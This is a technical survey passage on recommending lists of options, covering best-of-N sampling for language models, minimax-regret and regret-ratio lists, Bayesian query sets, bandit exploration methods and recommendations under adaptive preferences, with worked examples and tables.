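Li and Zhu suggest that the neural network works better than the search as the number of dimensions grows. They compared the two only on the one- and two-dimensional problems, so the evidence is weak.

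### Language models as policies

A language model is also a policy, since it defines a probability distribution over answers. Running it m times on the same question gives m independent draws. In *best-of-N sampling*, a system generates N answers, scores each one and returns the best. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies this to writing code, scoring each program by running tests on it. It calls the expected highest score among k answers *max@k*, which is the set value of k independent draws. If an answer can only pass or fail, max@k becomes *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers passes.

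Standard training raises the average score of a single answer. Training can instead raise the score of the best of several answers, which makes improvements matter more where a single answer rarely passes. Raising the pass rate of a single answer from 5% to 6% increases the chance that at least one of eight passes from 34% to 39%. Raising it from 90% to 91% makes practically no difference, because at least one of the eight would almost certainly pass anyway. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training for the best score keeps a model's answers diverse and helps it solve more problems.

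*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives a formula for how often a particular answer y ends up as the best of N. If the model generates y with probability p and a lower-scoring answer with probability P, then y wins with probability

$$(P+p)^N-P^N.$$

When four answers are sampled and only the best is kept, a top-scoring answer that the model gives 5% of the time is kept 19% of the time. A middling answer that the model gives 10% of the time, and that scores higher than 45% of the model's answers, is kept only 5% of the time. Training for the best of four therefore puts more weight on rare, excellent answers.

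This makes a model hedge between approaches that might score well, but it doesn't by itself serve people with different tastes if the same score applies to everyone. Suppose 60% of people in mourning want secular words of comfort and 40% want religious ones. A model trained to please as many people as possible with one answer will always give a secular one. If each person sees two independent answers and picks the one they like, the best policy gives secular answers 60% of the time, and 76% of people find the kind they want. If the model writes the two answers together, it can offer one of each and satisfy everyone.

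For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. Three answers were hand-picked, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was a language model's default answer. The main dimensions ran from traditional to secular values, and from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression.

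People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used another model to classify the values in the answers. In English, almost all the models had average scores on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences in the range that the models covered.

Drawing several answers from the same model helped little. On average across the models, a set of four independent answers included a traditional answer for only 15% of requests and a survival-oriented one for 30%. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably help, since two answers can be worded differently and still express the same values.

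Zhang and colleagues then asked each model for four answers at once that should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. A model drawing answers independently at the original rate would need at least 23 per set to reach 60%. These figures measure only whether a set contains a given kind of answer, not whether people with those values would find the answer any good.

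A lack of variety also limits what an adviser can learn, because people can't show a preference for something they never see. Zhang and colleagues tested four standard methods of adapting a model to people's preferences. All four did better with sets of answers that one model wrote together than with answers that 21 models wrote separately.

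## What can be guaranteed without a probability model of preferences?

Calculating a set value requires probabilities, either for each type of user or for the hidden part of the utility, and advisers often have no good basis for them. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The agency's officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but find it very hard to state their preferences in full. Advisers in fields like this usually also have no record of past choices to learn from.

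An adviser without a probability model of preferences can still list the utility functions it can't rule out and look for options that do reasonably well under all of them. For example, it may know that an official values both fairness and efficiency, but not how much weight she gives each.

### The maximum regret of a list

Let W be the set of utility functions that the adviser considers possible, and let V_w(a) be the utility of option a to someone with utility function w. Viappiani and Boutilier define the *maximum regret* of a list S as

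$$\mathrm{MR}(S)=\max_{w\in W}\Big[\max_b V_w(b)-\max_{a\in S}V_w(a)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the regret of the list for one person, as in the restaurant example. It concerns a single list, unlike the regret that a learning program accumulates over time. The adviser chooses the list with the lowest maximum regret. This works like a game in which the adviser picks a list, an opponent picks the possible person for whom the list has the highest regret, and that person picks her favourite option from it.

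The formula spreads the options out, even though it has no term for diversity. Each option on a list has a region of W, made up of the people who would pick it. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the list's maximum regret is the largest regret anyone in W has with the option she picks. A near-copy of a listed option splits that option's region in two and helps hardly anyone. To lower the maximum regret, a new option must suit the person with the most regret better than anything already on the list.

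Their earlier example with five products shows this. A product's utility is w times its first attribute plus (1 − w) times its second, and the adviser knows only that w is between 0 and 1.

| Product | First attribute | Second attribute | Maximum regret alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| P3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| P4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| P5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

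The safest single product, P5, is nobody's favourite, and the best pair, P1 and P4, does not include it. People with w below 0.511 pick P1, and the rest pick P4. Among those who pick P1, the worst served is someone with w = 0, who gets 0.68 when P3 would have given 0.75. Among those who pick P4, the worst served is someone at the border, w = 0.511, who gets 0.511 when P2 would have given 0.558. The pair's maximum regret is therefore 0.07.

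Adding P3 as a third product closes the larger gap and leaves a maximum regret of 0.047. Adding P2 instead leaves it at 0.07, because the person with w = 0 is no better off. With all four of these products on the list, everyone finds her favourite, so the regret is zero.

### Finding the list

With very many options and possible utility functions, the adviser can't check every combination. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by building up a short list of difficult cases:

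1. Start with a few of the possible utility functions.
2. Find the list of m options with the lowest maximum regret for these functions alone. An integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can do this.
3. Search all of W for the person who regrets this list most. This takes one calculation for each option's region.
4. If her regret is higher than the figure from step 2, add her utility function to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

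The maximum regret of the best list is at least the figure from step 2, because that figure is computed without most of W, and at most the regret from step 3, because an actual list achieves it. When the two bounds are equal, that list is optimal.

This worked for products with 15 yes-or-no attributes, which had more than 5,000 feasible versions on average. The best pair took 0.75 seconds to find, but the best set of five took over 12 minutes. For a database of 506 houses, a different exact method needed 277 seconds for a pair and wasn't practical for three. *Efficient exact computation of setwise minimax regret for interactive preference elicitation* (Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson, 2021) aims to speed up exact calculations of this kind.

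A faster method starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds the option that the worst-served person would have preferred. It found lists of five in 0.2 seconds for the products with 15 attributes. Viappiani and Boutilier tested it on databases of 81 and 187 options, with simulated users who had already answered five questions. Its lists had lower maximum regret at every length than lists of the individually safest options.

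The greedy algorithm can still do badly. In the five-product example, it starts with P5 and adds P4, which gives a maximum regret of 0.45 instead of 0.07. Its 63% guarantee doesn't apply because the proof relies on diminishing returns, which maximum regret lacks. Adding P1 to P5 alone doesn't reduce the maximum regret, but adding it to P4 and P5 reduces it from 0.45 to 0.07. P1 lowers regret for people with a low w, but the maximum doesn't fall until P4 has lowered regret for people with a high w. Query iteration can repair such lists. Its regret version replaces each option with the one that has the lowest maximum regret in that option's region, and it reaches P1 and P4 from any pair of the five products.

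### A guarantee for every linear preference

Database researchers reached a similar idea while studying how to choose a few records to show a customer whose preferences are unknown. In *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010) measure the *regret ratio*, a person's regret divided by the utility of her favourite option. They look for m options that keep this ratio low for every linear utility function, meaning every weighted sum of the attributes with no negative weights.

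Their example is a database of five cars. A Toyota Prius has 51 miles per gallon and 134 horsepower, a Ford Fusion 41 and 191, and a Nissan Altima 35 and 198. The other two are worse than the Fusion on both counts. If the dealer can show only one car, the Fusion is the safest, but a buyer who cares only about fuel economy loses 20%, getting 41 miles per gallon instead of 51. If the dealer shows the Prius and the Fusion, the largest loss is 3.5%, for a buyer who cares only about power and gets 191 horsepower instead of 198.

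Two properties make this measure practical. Changing miles per gallon to kilometres per litre doesn't affect the result, because the possible weights include every rescaling. Adding cars that no buyer would like best doesn't affect it either, so a manufacturer can't influence the list by filling the database with them. Uniform sampling lacks the second property, as the bus network with ten paint colours showed.

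### The quarter circle

Suppose there are two attributes, and the options form a quarter circle. The option at angle θ has attributes (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°. A person's weights define a direction φ, and the option at angle θ gives her a utility of cos(θ − φ). Her favourite option is at θ = φ and gives her a utility of 1. If the nearest option on the list is ρ degrees away from it, she loses 1 − cos ρ.

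To serve everyone within ρ degrees, each option can cover an arc of at most 2ρ. So m options can cover the 90° range only if ρ is at least 45°/m. Dividing the range into m equal arcs and putting an option in the middle of each achieves this, and the largest loss is

$$1-\cos\!\Big(\frac{45^\circ}{m}\Big).$$

The table compares this with Nanongkai and colleagues' guarantee that the loss is at most 1/m for any database with two attributes. Their guarantee requires at least as many options as attributes, so it applies only from m = 2.

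| Options, m | Largest angle to an option | Largest loss on the quarter circle | Guarantee for any database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 29% | none |
| 2 | 22.5° | 7.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 15° | 3.4% | 33% |
| 5 | 9° | 1.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.5° | 0.3% | 10% |

The best pair is at 22.5° and 67.5°, so it includes neither extreme.

### Upper and lower bounds

The guarantee of 1/m comes from the following method of choosing the options. The method rescales the first attribute so that its highest value is 1, and lists the option with that value. It then divides the range of the first attribute into m − 1 equal strips and adds the option with the highest second attribute from each strip.

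Let v be any person's weight on the first attribute. The listed option from the same strip as her favourite is at least as good on the second attribute and at most 1/(m − 1) worse on the first, so she loses at most v/(m − 1) by choosing from the list. The list also contains an option with a first attribute of 1, so she gets at least v. Her loss is therefore at most 1/(m − 1) of what she gets. Her favourite's utility is the sum of what she gets and what she loses, so the loss is at most 1/m of that utility.

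With d attributes, the method divides all but one of them into t strips, which makes t^(d−1) boxes, and takes one option from each box. Nanongkai and colleagues prove that the regret ratio is then at most

$$\frac{d-1}{t+d-1},\qquad t=\Big\lfloor (m-d+1)^{1/(d-1)}\Big\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The size of the database doesn't matter.

In the other direction, they use the quarter circle to show that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of 1/m² for two attributes. The exact loss on the quarter circle is about 0.31/m² for large m. They leave open where the best guarantee lies between 1/m² and 1/m.

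With two attributes, the most anyone can lose by choosing from m well-chosen options instead of taking their favourite is of the order of 1/m². Suppose both attributes are rescaled to a maximum of 1, and the options that are somebody's favourite are arranged in a path from the best on one attribute to the best on the other. If a stretch of this path has length ℓ and the direction of people's weights turns by δ radians along it, someone whose favourite is inside the stretch loses at most ℓδ by taking the option at its end. The lengths of all the stretches add up to at most 2, and the turns add up to at most π/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, cutting the path into m stretches with roughly equal values of ℓδ therefore makes each ℓδ of the order of 1/m².

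### Why many attributes weaken the guarantee

An adviser must list at least as many options as there are attributes to guarantee anything. Suppose each of six options is excellent on a different attribute and worthless on the other five. If the list includes only five of the options, someone who cares only about the missing attribute gets nothing of value.

Beyond that minimum, the number of options needed grows quickly. The table gives the number at which the bound of Nanongkai and colleagues falls to 10%.

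| Attributes, d | Options needed for a guaranteed loss of at most 10% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 326 |
| 4 | 19,686 |
| 6 | about 185 million |

Part of this growth comes from the crude method of choosing options, but the number needed would still grow quickly with a better method. Suppose the options lie on a sphere, the equivalent of the quarter circle for more attributes. Halving the angle between people and their nearest option cuts the largest loss to about a quarter. This takes twice as many options with two attributes, but about 2^(d−1) times as many with d attributes, because the directions spread over d − 1 dimensions. That is 32 times as many for six attributes and 512 times as many for ten.

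Losses on real databases are usually smaller than the worst case. With six attributes and 20 options, the bound is 83%, but the best method in the experiments of Nanongkai and colleagues never had a loss above 16%. With ten options, their lowest losses were below 1% on three real databases with two to six attributes. On a fourth, with nine attributes, their main method had a loss of almost 17%. They suggest showing about twice as many options as there are attributes, which kept the loss below 20% in their tests.

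The main method was again to keep adding the option that the worst-served person is missing. Finding the best list exactly is NP-hard for three or more attributes, so long lists generally require shortcuts like this one.

### Other utility functions and other measures

These results depend on linear utility, under which a very good engine can make up for terrible fuel economy. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) considers utility functions that multiply the attributes instead of adding them. If every attribute lies between 1 and 2, its bound on the regret ratio is ln(1 + 1/t), with t as above. For two attributes, this is 41% for three options and 5% for 20. But the guarantee becomes much weaker if attributes can be close to zero, because one attribute near zero makes the whole product small. If they range from 0.1 to 2, the general version of the bound gives 69%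 for 20 options.

Like the 63% guarantee for the greedy algorithm, a regret ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. *Rank-Regret Minimization* (2021) avoids this by guaranteeing a rank, for example that the list includes one of each person's ten favourite options. But ranks can make a small loss look large when a database contains many similar options. If the quarter circle has an option every tenth of a degree, the best list of five gives some people only their 180th choice, although its utility is just 1.2% lower than that of their favourite.

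### Worst case or average?

The worst-case and expected-value approaches can choose quite different lists. Suppose the restaurant can again offer two dishes, now chosen from the best fish (F1), the meat dish (M), the compromise (C) and a new vegetable gratin (G). 60% of its guests prefer fish, 39% prefer meat and 1% are vegetarians. Vegetarians value the gratin at 6 and the other dishes at 0, while everyone else values the gratin at 4.

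| Pair | Fish lover gets | Meat lover gets | Vegetarian gets | Set value | Maximum regret | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and M | 10 | 8 | 0 | **9.12** | 6 | 0 |
| F1 and C | 10 | 5 | 0 | 7.95 | 6 | 0 |
| F1 and G | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7.62 | **4** | 4 |
| C and M | 5 | 8 | 0 | 6.12 | 6 | 0 |
| M and G | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.58 | 6 | 4 |
| C and G | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.01 | 5 | **5** |

The pair F1 and M has the highest set value, while the pair F1 and G has the lowest maximum regret. Replacing the meat dish with the gratin protects the one guest in a hundred who is vegetarian, but lowers the average guest's score by 1.5 points. If the share of fish lovers stays at 60%, the swap raises the set value only when more than 16% of guests are vegetarians.

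The last column belongs to a third criterion, *maximin utility*, which Viappiani and Kroer (2013) extend to lists in *Robust Optimization of Recommendation Sets with the Maximin Utility Criterion*. It maximises the utility of whoever ends up with least:

$$\min_{w\in W}\;\max_{a\in S}V_w(a).$$

Here it chooses C and G, so that every guest gets at least 5. In simulations with randomly generated products of five features, recommending two products instead of one raised this minimum from 0.19 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third product raised it to 0.37, and further products did not increase it.

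Viappiani and Kroer recommend maximin for high-stakes decisions that require the strongest guarantees, but accept that expected utility often leads to better recommendations. A more basic problem is that maximin can't rank menus if one possible guest is ill and gets nothing from any dish, because every menu then has a minimum of 0. No menu would serve her better than another, so her regret is always 0 and doesn't affect the maximum regret. Minimizing maximum regret therefore seems the better default when the adviser has no probabilities, unless the decision-maker needs a fixed minimum.

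Maximum regret also limits expected regret, because an average can't exceed the maximum. A restaurant that serves F1 and G therefore loses at most 4 points per guest on average, whatever the mix of guests, while one that serves F1 and M could lose 6 if every guest were vegetarian. The lower limit is useful if the adviser's probabilities might be badly wrong. If the probabilities are right, F1 and M has an expected regret of 0.06, compared with 1.56 for F1 and G.

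The criteria sometimes agree. When Viappiani and Boutilier assumed that every weight w was equally likely in the five-product example, the best single product changed from P5 to P2, but the best pair was still P1 and P4. On the quarter circle, the evenly spaced list is also the best on average if all directions are equally likely, and its average loss is about a third of its largest loss.

The adviser still has to judge which preferences are possible. A menu's maximum regret is the same whether vegetarians are 10% of the guests or one in a million, but if the adviser leaves them out of W, the best menu becomes F1 and M, with a maximum regret of zero. Ruling out extreme preferences can also make a guarantee much stronger. If nobody's direction on the quarter circle is within 15° of either end, two options are enough to limit the loss to 3.4%, instead of three.

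## What changes when the adviser learns from repeated choices?

An adviser who will advise the same person again can also use a list to learn what that person prefers. If a couple picks a terraced house over a flat, the estate agent learns something about the hidden part of their preferences and can use it to choose what to show them next. So it might seem worthwhile to include a house the agent doesn't expect them to like, to see how they react.

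### When the best list is also the best question

Suppose there is one further round. The adviser shows a list S, the decision-maker says which option she likes best, and the adviser then recommends a single option from everything available. The value of S as a question is the expected utility of that final recommendation:

$$Q(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\;\max_b\,\mathbb{E}[V(b)\mid x\text{ picked}].$$

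The table compares Q with the set value for the six pairs of dishes in the restaurant example. A guest who gets no value from either dish picks one at random.

| Pair | Value as a menu | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and M | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| F2 and M | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| F1 and C | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| F2 and C | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| C and M | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| F1 and F2 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

A mediocre menu can work very well as a question about the guest's preferences. If a guest picks the second-best fish over the compromise, she must be a fish lover, so the adviser can then bring her the best fish. But no pair works better as a question than F1 and M, which is also the best menu.

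In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed that this is true in general. Their later paper gives the full argument. Here f is the set value, S* is the best list of m options, and S is any other list of m options.

1. For each option x on S, find the best single recommendation after the decision-maker picks x. Together, these recommendations form a new list, S′. (This is one step of query iteration.)
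2. Someone who answers the question S with x receives the matching option on S′. If she saw S′ as a menu, she could take that option or one she liked better. So f(S′) is at least Q(S).
3. S* is the best menu, so f(S*) is at least f(S′).
4. After she picks from S*, the adviser can simply recommend the option she picked. So Q(S*) is at least f(S*).

Putting these together,

$$Q(S^*)\ge f(S^*)\ge f(S')\ge Q(S).$$

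The argument assumes that she always picks her favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier show that it still holds for one simple kind of error, in which she has the same small chance of picking each wrong option, if the adviser may also use shorter lists.

The same holds without probabilities. Asking the person to choose from the list with the lowest maximum regret also leaves the lowest maximum regret after the worst-case answer. In the earlier example with five products, the best single recommendation has a maximum regret of 0.50. After the person chooses between P1 and P4, the best recommendation has a maximum regret of at most 0.07, and no other pair guarantees less.

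An adviser who can use the same list to ask and to recommend doesn't need a separate phase for each, so Viappiani and Boutilier suggest letting the user decide when to stop. Searching for the best list also saves computing time. On their database of 506 options, it took two days, while finding the best question directly took two weeks. The adviser gains nothing by asking about imaginary products, because some list of real ones is at least as good a question.

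However, this result applies only when the adviser plans one question ahead. Suppose a restaurant's guests have four equally likely tastes. Each taste has a specialist dish, worth 10 to guests with that taste and nothing to others. Two broad dishes are also available, one worth 4 to guests with tastes 1 and 2 and the other worth 4 to guests with tastes 3 and 4. The best pair is any two specialists, with a set value of 5, compared with 4 for the two broad dishes. But when either pair is used as a question before a single final recommendation, it is worth 5.

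If the guest comes back every evening and chooses from two dishes each time, the adviser can learn from her choices. If it starts with the broad dishes, she gets 4 on the first evening, and her pick rules out two tastes, so she gets 10 every evening after that. If it starts with two specialists, she gets an average of 5 on the first evening, at most 7.5 on the second and 10 after that. Over two evenings, starting with the broad dishes gives her 14, compared with at most 12.5 for the specialists. Over several rounds, a slightly worse first list can be better overall if the adviser learns more from it.

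### Updating on a comparison

To use a pick, the adviser has to revise its beliefs about options the person hasn't seen. Li and Zhu give formulas for doing this after a single comparison, when the hidden part follows a Gaussian process. Let D = U(a₁) − U(a₂) be the difference between the hidden parts of two options. The decision-maker prefers a₁ exactly when

$$D>\tau,\qquad \tau=Y(a_2)-Y(a_1).$$

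The adviser knows both measured qualities, so it knows the threshold τ. Let s be the standard deviation of D, and let c be the covariance between D and the hidden part of any option a. If all the hidden parts average zero beforehand, then after she picks a₁,

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)]=\frac{c}{s}\,\lambda,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[U(a)]=\sigma^2-\frac{c^2}{s^2}\,\lambda(\lambda-\alpha),$$

$$\text{where}\quad\alpha=\frac{\tau}{s},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}.$$

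The formulas work because, for jointly normal variables, U(a) equals (c/s²)D plus a remainder independent of D, so the comparison gives no information about the remainder. The comparison raises the average of D from 0 to sλ, which changes the average of U(a) by (c/s²) × sλ = cλ/s.

Suppose two unrelated houses, A and B, have equal measured quality, with σ = 2 points. If the buyer picks A, the expected hidden part of A rises to 1.13 and B's falls to −1.13. The choice also changes the estimate for a third house she has never seen, if it has a correlation of 0.9 with A and none with B. Its expected hidden part rises to 1.02, and the standard deviation of that hidden part falls from 2 to 1.72.

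A surprising pick changes the adviser's estimates more. If A had been two points worse than B in measured quality and she had still picked it, the estimate of A's hidden part would have risen to 1.83. If A had been two points better, the estimate would have risen by only 0.58.

These formulas are exact for the first comparison but not for later ones, because they assume that the adviser's beliefs are jointly normal. After she picks A, the adviser knows that D is above zero, so the bell curve for D loses its left half. Li and Zhu's tractable method replaces this truncated curve with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. In this example, the replacement gives D a 9% chance of being below zero, so if the adviser asked the same question again, it would expect a 9% chance of her contradicting herself, although the model assumes that she never does.

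Picking one of five options makes four comparisons at once, so with lists longer than two, the approximation starts with the first pick. The adviser can avoid it by simulating many possible decision-makers and discarding those who would have picked differently. This becomes slow after many picks, when few simulated decision-makers are left.

### What learning costs over many rounds

With many rounds, or many users with similar tastes, the adviser can judge a learning method by its *cumulative regret*. If it shows the list S_t in round t, its cumulative regret over T rounds is

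$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f(S^*)-f(S_t)\big].$$

Cumulative regret compares the lists shown with the list the adviser would have shown if it had known the distribution of tastes from the start, whereas the regret of a set compares a list with the person's favourite among all the options. If cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

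Computer scientists call problems in which an adviser learns from repeated choices *bandit problems*, after slot machines, because a player learns only about the machine she plays. In the simplest case, there are K options, each with an unknown average value between 0 and 1, and the adviser shows each user one option. Under *explore-then-commit*, the first N users each see one option drawn uniformly at random, and everyone else sees the option with the best average so far.

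1. Exploration costs at most 1 per user, so at most N in total.
2. Each option gets about N/K trials, so its estimated average is off by roughly √(K/N).
3. The option that looks best is then at most about 2√(K/N) worse than the true best, which costs the remaining users up to 2T√(K/N).

The sum N + 2T√(K/N) is lowest at N = K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where it equals 3K^(1/3) T^(2/3). With eight options and a million users, the adviser would explore on 20,000 of them. Exploring on more would give too many users poor recommendations, while exploring on fewer would make the adviser too likely to commit to a bad option.

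Adaptive methods stop showing an option once it looks clearly worse. *Thompson sampling*, for example, draws a plausible value for each option from the adviser's current beliefs and shows the option with the highest draw. Recognising that an option is worse than the best by Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds about 1/Δ in total. With K options, if all the inferior ones have the same gap, the regret is about K/Δ. It also can't exceed ΔT over T rounds, because no round adds more than Δ. The regret is largest when these two limits are equal, at Δ = √(K/T), and is then about √(KT).

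Explore-then-commit can't match this because the adviser must fix N before learning the gaps. In the example with eight options, each option gets 2,500 trials, even if it is clearly bad after 100. To halve the average regret per user, an adaptive method needs four times as many users, and explore-then-commit needs eight times as many.

### Why platforms still explore uniformly

*Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025) reports that recommendation platforms often explore by recommending items uniformly at random anyway. This method is easy to build and works with any machine-learning model that predicts what users like. Platforms may also need a minimum amount of random data to evaluate other policies later. None of these reasons depends on whether a random item suits the user, whereas the case for drawing uniformly from near-optimal plans does.

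Many platforms use *epsilon-greedy* exploration, which gives a share ε of users a random item and everyone else the item that currently looks best. If ε stays constant, the platform keeps showing random items at the same rate, and regret grows in proportion to T. Platforms often set ε by habit or ad hoc rules.

Che, McInerney and colleagues at Netflix propose calculating a separate exploration rate for each batch of users, because platforms typically update their models about once a day rather than after every click. Their method starts with a normal distribution for the unknown appeal of each new item. It then simulates how far the estimates would move after each batch under a given schedule of exploration rates. More exploration lets the estimates move further apart, which raises the expected value of the highest one. The gain comes from an expected maximum, as it does with a list of options,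 but here the platform makes the choice instead of the user. The program adjusts the schedule to minimise expected regret, and does so again after each batch.

They tested this in simulations based on film ratings. The table gives average regret for three arrival patterns on the Netflix data, with five new items and about 5,000 users.

| Method | Steady arrivals | Slow start | Early spike |
|---|---|---|---|
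| Best constant ε | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Explore on the first batch only | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Explore on a budget of order T^(2/3) | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Re-optimise after each batch | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.097 |

Exploring only in the first batch did badly with a slow start because that batch had just about 100 users. The re-optimised schedule had lower regret than Thompson sampling in all 36 settings tested, even though Thompson sampling has a better theoretical rate. Those rates describe performance after a great many updates, but these simulations had between five and ten.

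Che and McInerney also overstate their results when they claim that their method consistently matches or beats the best simple rule. With 15 items, 5,000 users and a slow start, its regret on the Netflix data was 0.157, compared with 0.104 for the rule with a budget of order T^(2/3). That comparison was unfair to their method, since they chose the rule's constant with hindsight. The simulated users also followed the same kind of linear model that the method assumes, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would work with real users.

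### Learning which list to show

These platforms learn about single items. Learning about lists is harder because there are far more of them. If the adviser treated every list of five from 1,000 options as a separate slot machine, it would have 8 trillion machines to try, and the bound of √(KT) would be useless until T was at least that large. The adviser therefore has to assume something about how people choose.

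*Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, 2008) studies search users who scan a list of results from the top and click the first relevant one, or leave without clicking. Its *ranked bandits* method runs a separate learning program for each position. The program for the third position gets credit only if the user clicks there, which happens only if the first two results were irrelevant to her. It therefore learns which result adds most to the ones above it, and the whole list approaches the one the greedy algorithm would build.

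This explains why their bound compares the method with only 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best list's value. Suppose a search term has six equally common meanings. Page A covers meanings 1, 2 and 3, page B covers 4, 5 and 6, and page C covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method learns to show C first, because it satisfies the most users, and then A or B second, which adds one more meaning. Five users in six find what they want, which is better than 63%, but A and B together would satisfy everyone. Because the method keeps losing a sixth of the users however long it runs, its regret against the best list grows in proportion to T.

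A better algorithm can't overcome this limit in general without much more computing time. Even when the adviser knows everyone's preferences, no known fast method always finds the best list, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that none can guarantee more than 63% of its value. A fast learner with low regret against the best list would exceed 63%, because we could run it on simulated users with known preferences and read off a nearly optimal list.

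Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, compare their learner with the full value of the best list. They can do this because their model is simpler. Each option i has a single score v_i, and a user picks it from a list S with probability

$$\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S}v_j}.$$

The adviser sees only which option the person picks and wants the picks to have a high average score. It has to learn only n scores, one for each option, and the best list is easy to compute from them.

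This simplicity removes most of the reasons a list is valuable in the rest of the theory. An option's score is the same for every user, so a varied list can't serve people with different tastes. When the adviser can choose the list's length, the best list contains only the highest-scoring option. The bounds therefore describe how fast an adviser can find good options, not options that complement each other.

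When the list has a fixed length, users' imperfect choices can make it best to include weak options that few will pick. A common type of adaptive method tends to leave these options out because it judges each option by the highest score that the evidence still allows. Bengs and Hüllermeier instead draw a random score for each option from its plausible range.

Retailers face a related problem, in which customers may buy nothing. In a *multinomial logit bandit*, the probability of buying a product follows the same formula, with an extra term for buying nothing. The retailer knows its profit on each product but not how attractive the products are. *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* adds a bonus for variety, which again makes the best list hard to find, so the learner's performance is again compared with a fixed fraction of that list's value.

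The table compares the bounds for n options, lists of m and T rounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Problem | Feedback in each round | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked bandits | First relevant result, if any | 1 − 1/e of the best list's value | At most m√(nT log n) |
| Preselection, fixed length | Option picked | Best list of that length | Between √(nT) and √(nT log T) |
| Preselection, free length | Option picked | Best single option | At least √T in the worst case; of order log T for fixed gaps between scores |
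| Logit bandit with a variety bonus | Option picked, or none | A fixed fraction of the best list's value | Of order √T, up to logarithms |

All of these rates are close to √T, but comparing them alone would be misleading because the benchmarks differ so much. An adviser with zero regret against the first row's benchmark may still fail a large share of the users whom the best list would have satisfied.

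In the preselection model with a fixed length, longer lists don't improve the order of the regret bound, at least until the list holds a quarter of all options. They may still help in practice. In simulations with 5 to 15 options, Bengs and Hüllermeier's method for lists of free length had much lower regret than a leading method that compares two options at a time.

### When recommendations change what people want

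So far, the person's tastes have stayed the same while the adviser learned about them. But someone who watches a lot of true crime may come to want more of it, partly because of what the platform recommended.

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models repeated choices with a *memory vector*, which records each item's share of the person's past picks. In each round, the adviser shows a menu of m items out of n, and the person picks one with probability proportional to its current score. The scores depend on the memory vector in a way the adviser doesn't know at first. Each pick earns the adviser a reward, such as advertising income, which can change arbitrarily from round to round. Regret therefore measures the adviser's lost reward and doesn't account for the person's welfare.

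The adviser must also keep the person's picks varied enough that their distribution over all T rounds has at least a given entropy. A varied menu doesn't satisfy this requirement if she always picks the same kind of item.

Agarwal and Brown prove that every method can have regret proportional to T against a natural benchmark, the best fixed way of drawing menus, even if the method knows exactly how the scores depend on the past. This is because some histories are almost irreversible. Suppose someone picks only jazz for 500 rounds, and folk music then becomes much more profitable. Even if she picks only folk for the next 500 rounds, jazz will still make up half of her history. If she likes what she has heard often, an adviser who had promoted folk from the start would earn more in each of those later 500 rounds, but nobody could have known at the start that folk would become more profitable.

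They prove the same for another benchmark, the best mix of picks the adviser could produce from a perfectly balanced history. Aiming for that mix moves the person away from the balanced history, and the adviser may then be unable to produce it.

Their own benchmark includes only mixes of picks that the adviser can produce immediately after any history. Their method has regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, against the best of these mixes that also meets the entropy requirement. At that rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

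The proof relies on diversity because only varied mixes of choices can always be produced by the adviser. Suppose there are 1,000 items, menus have five places, and scores stay between 0.1 and 1. If the person has lost interest in one item and likes everything else as much as possible, she picks that item at most 0.1/4.1 = 2.4% of the time, even if it is on every menu, so the adviser cannot meet a target of 90% for it. But a perfectly even mix requires her to pick it only 0.1% of the time, which the adviser can achieve by listing it more often than the items she likes.

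Agarwal and Brown show that if no score is too low, the adviser can produce an even mix over any large group of items, whatever the person has picked before. Combinations of these mixes come close to every mix with high enough entropy. The restricted benchmark therefore leaves out little for an adviser who must keep consumption varied anyway.

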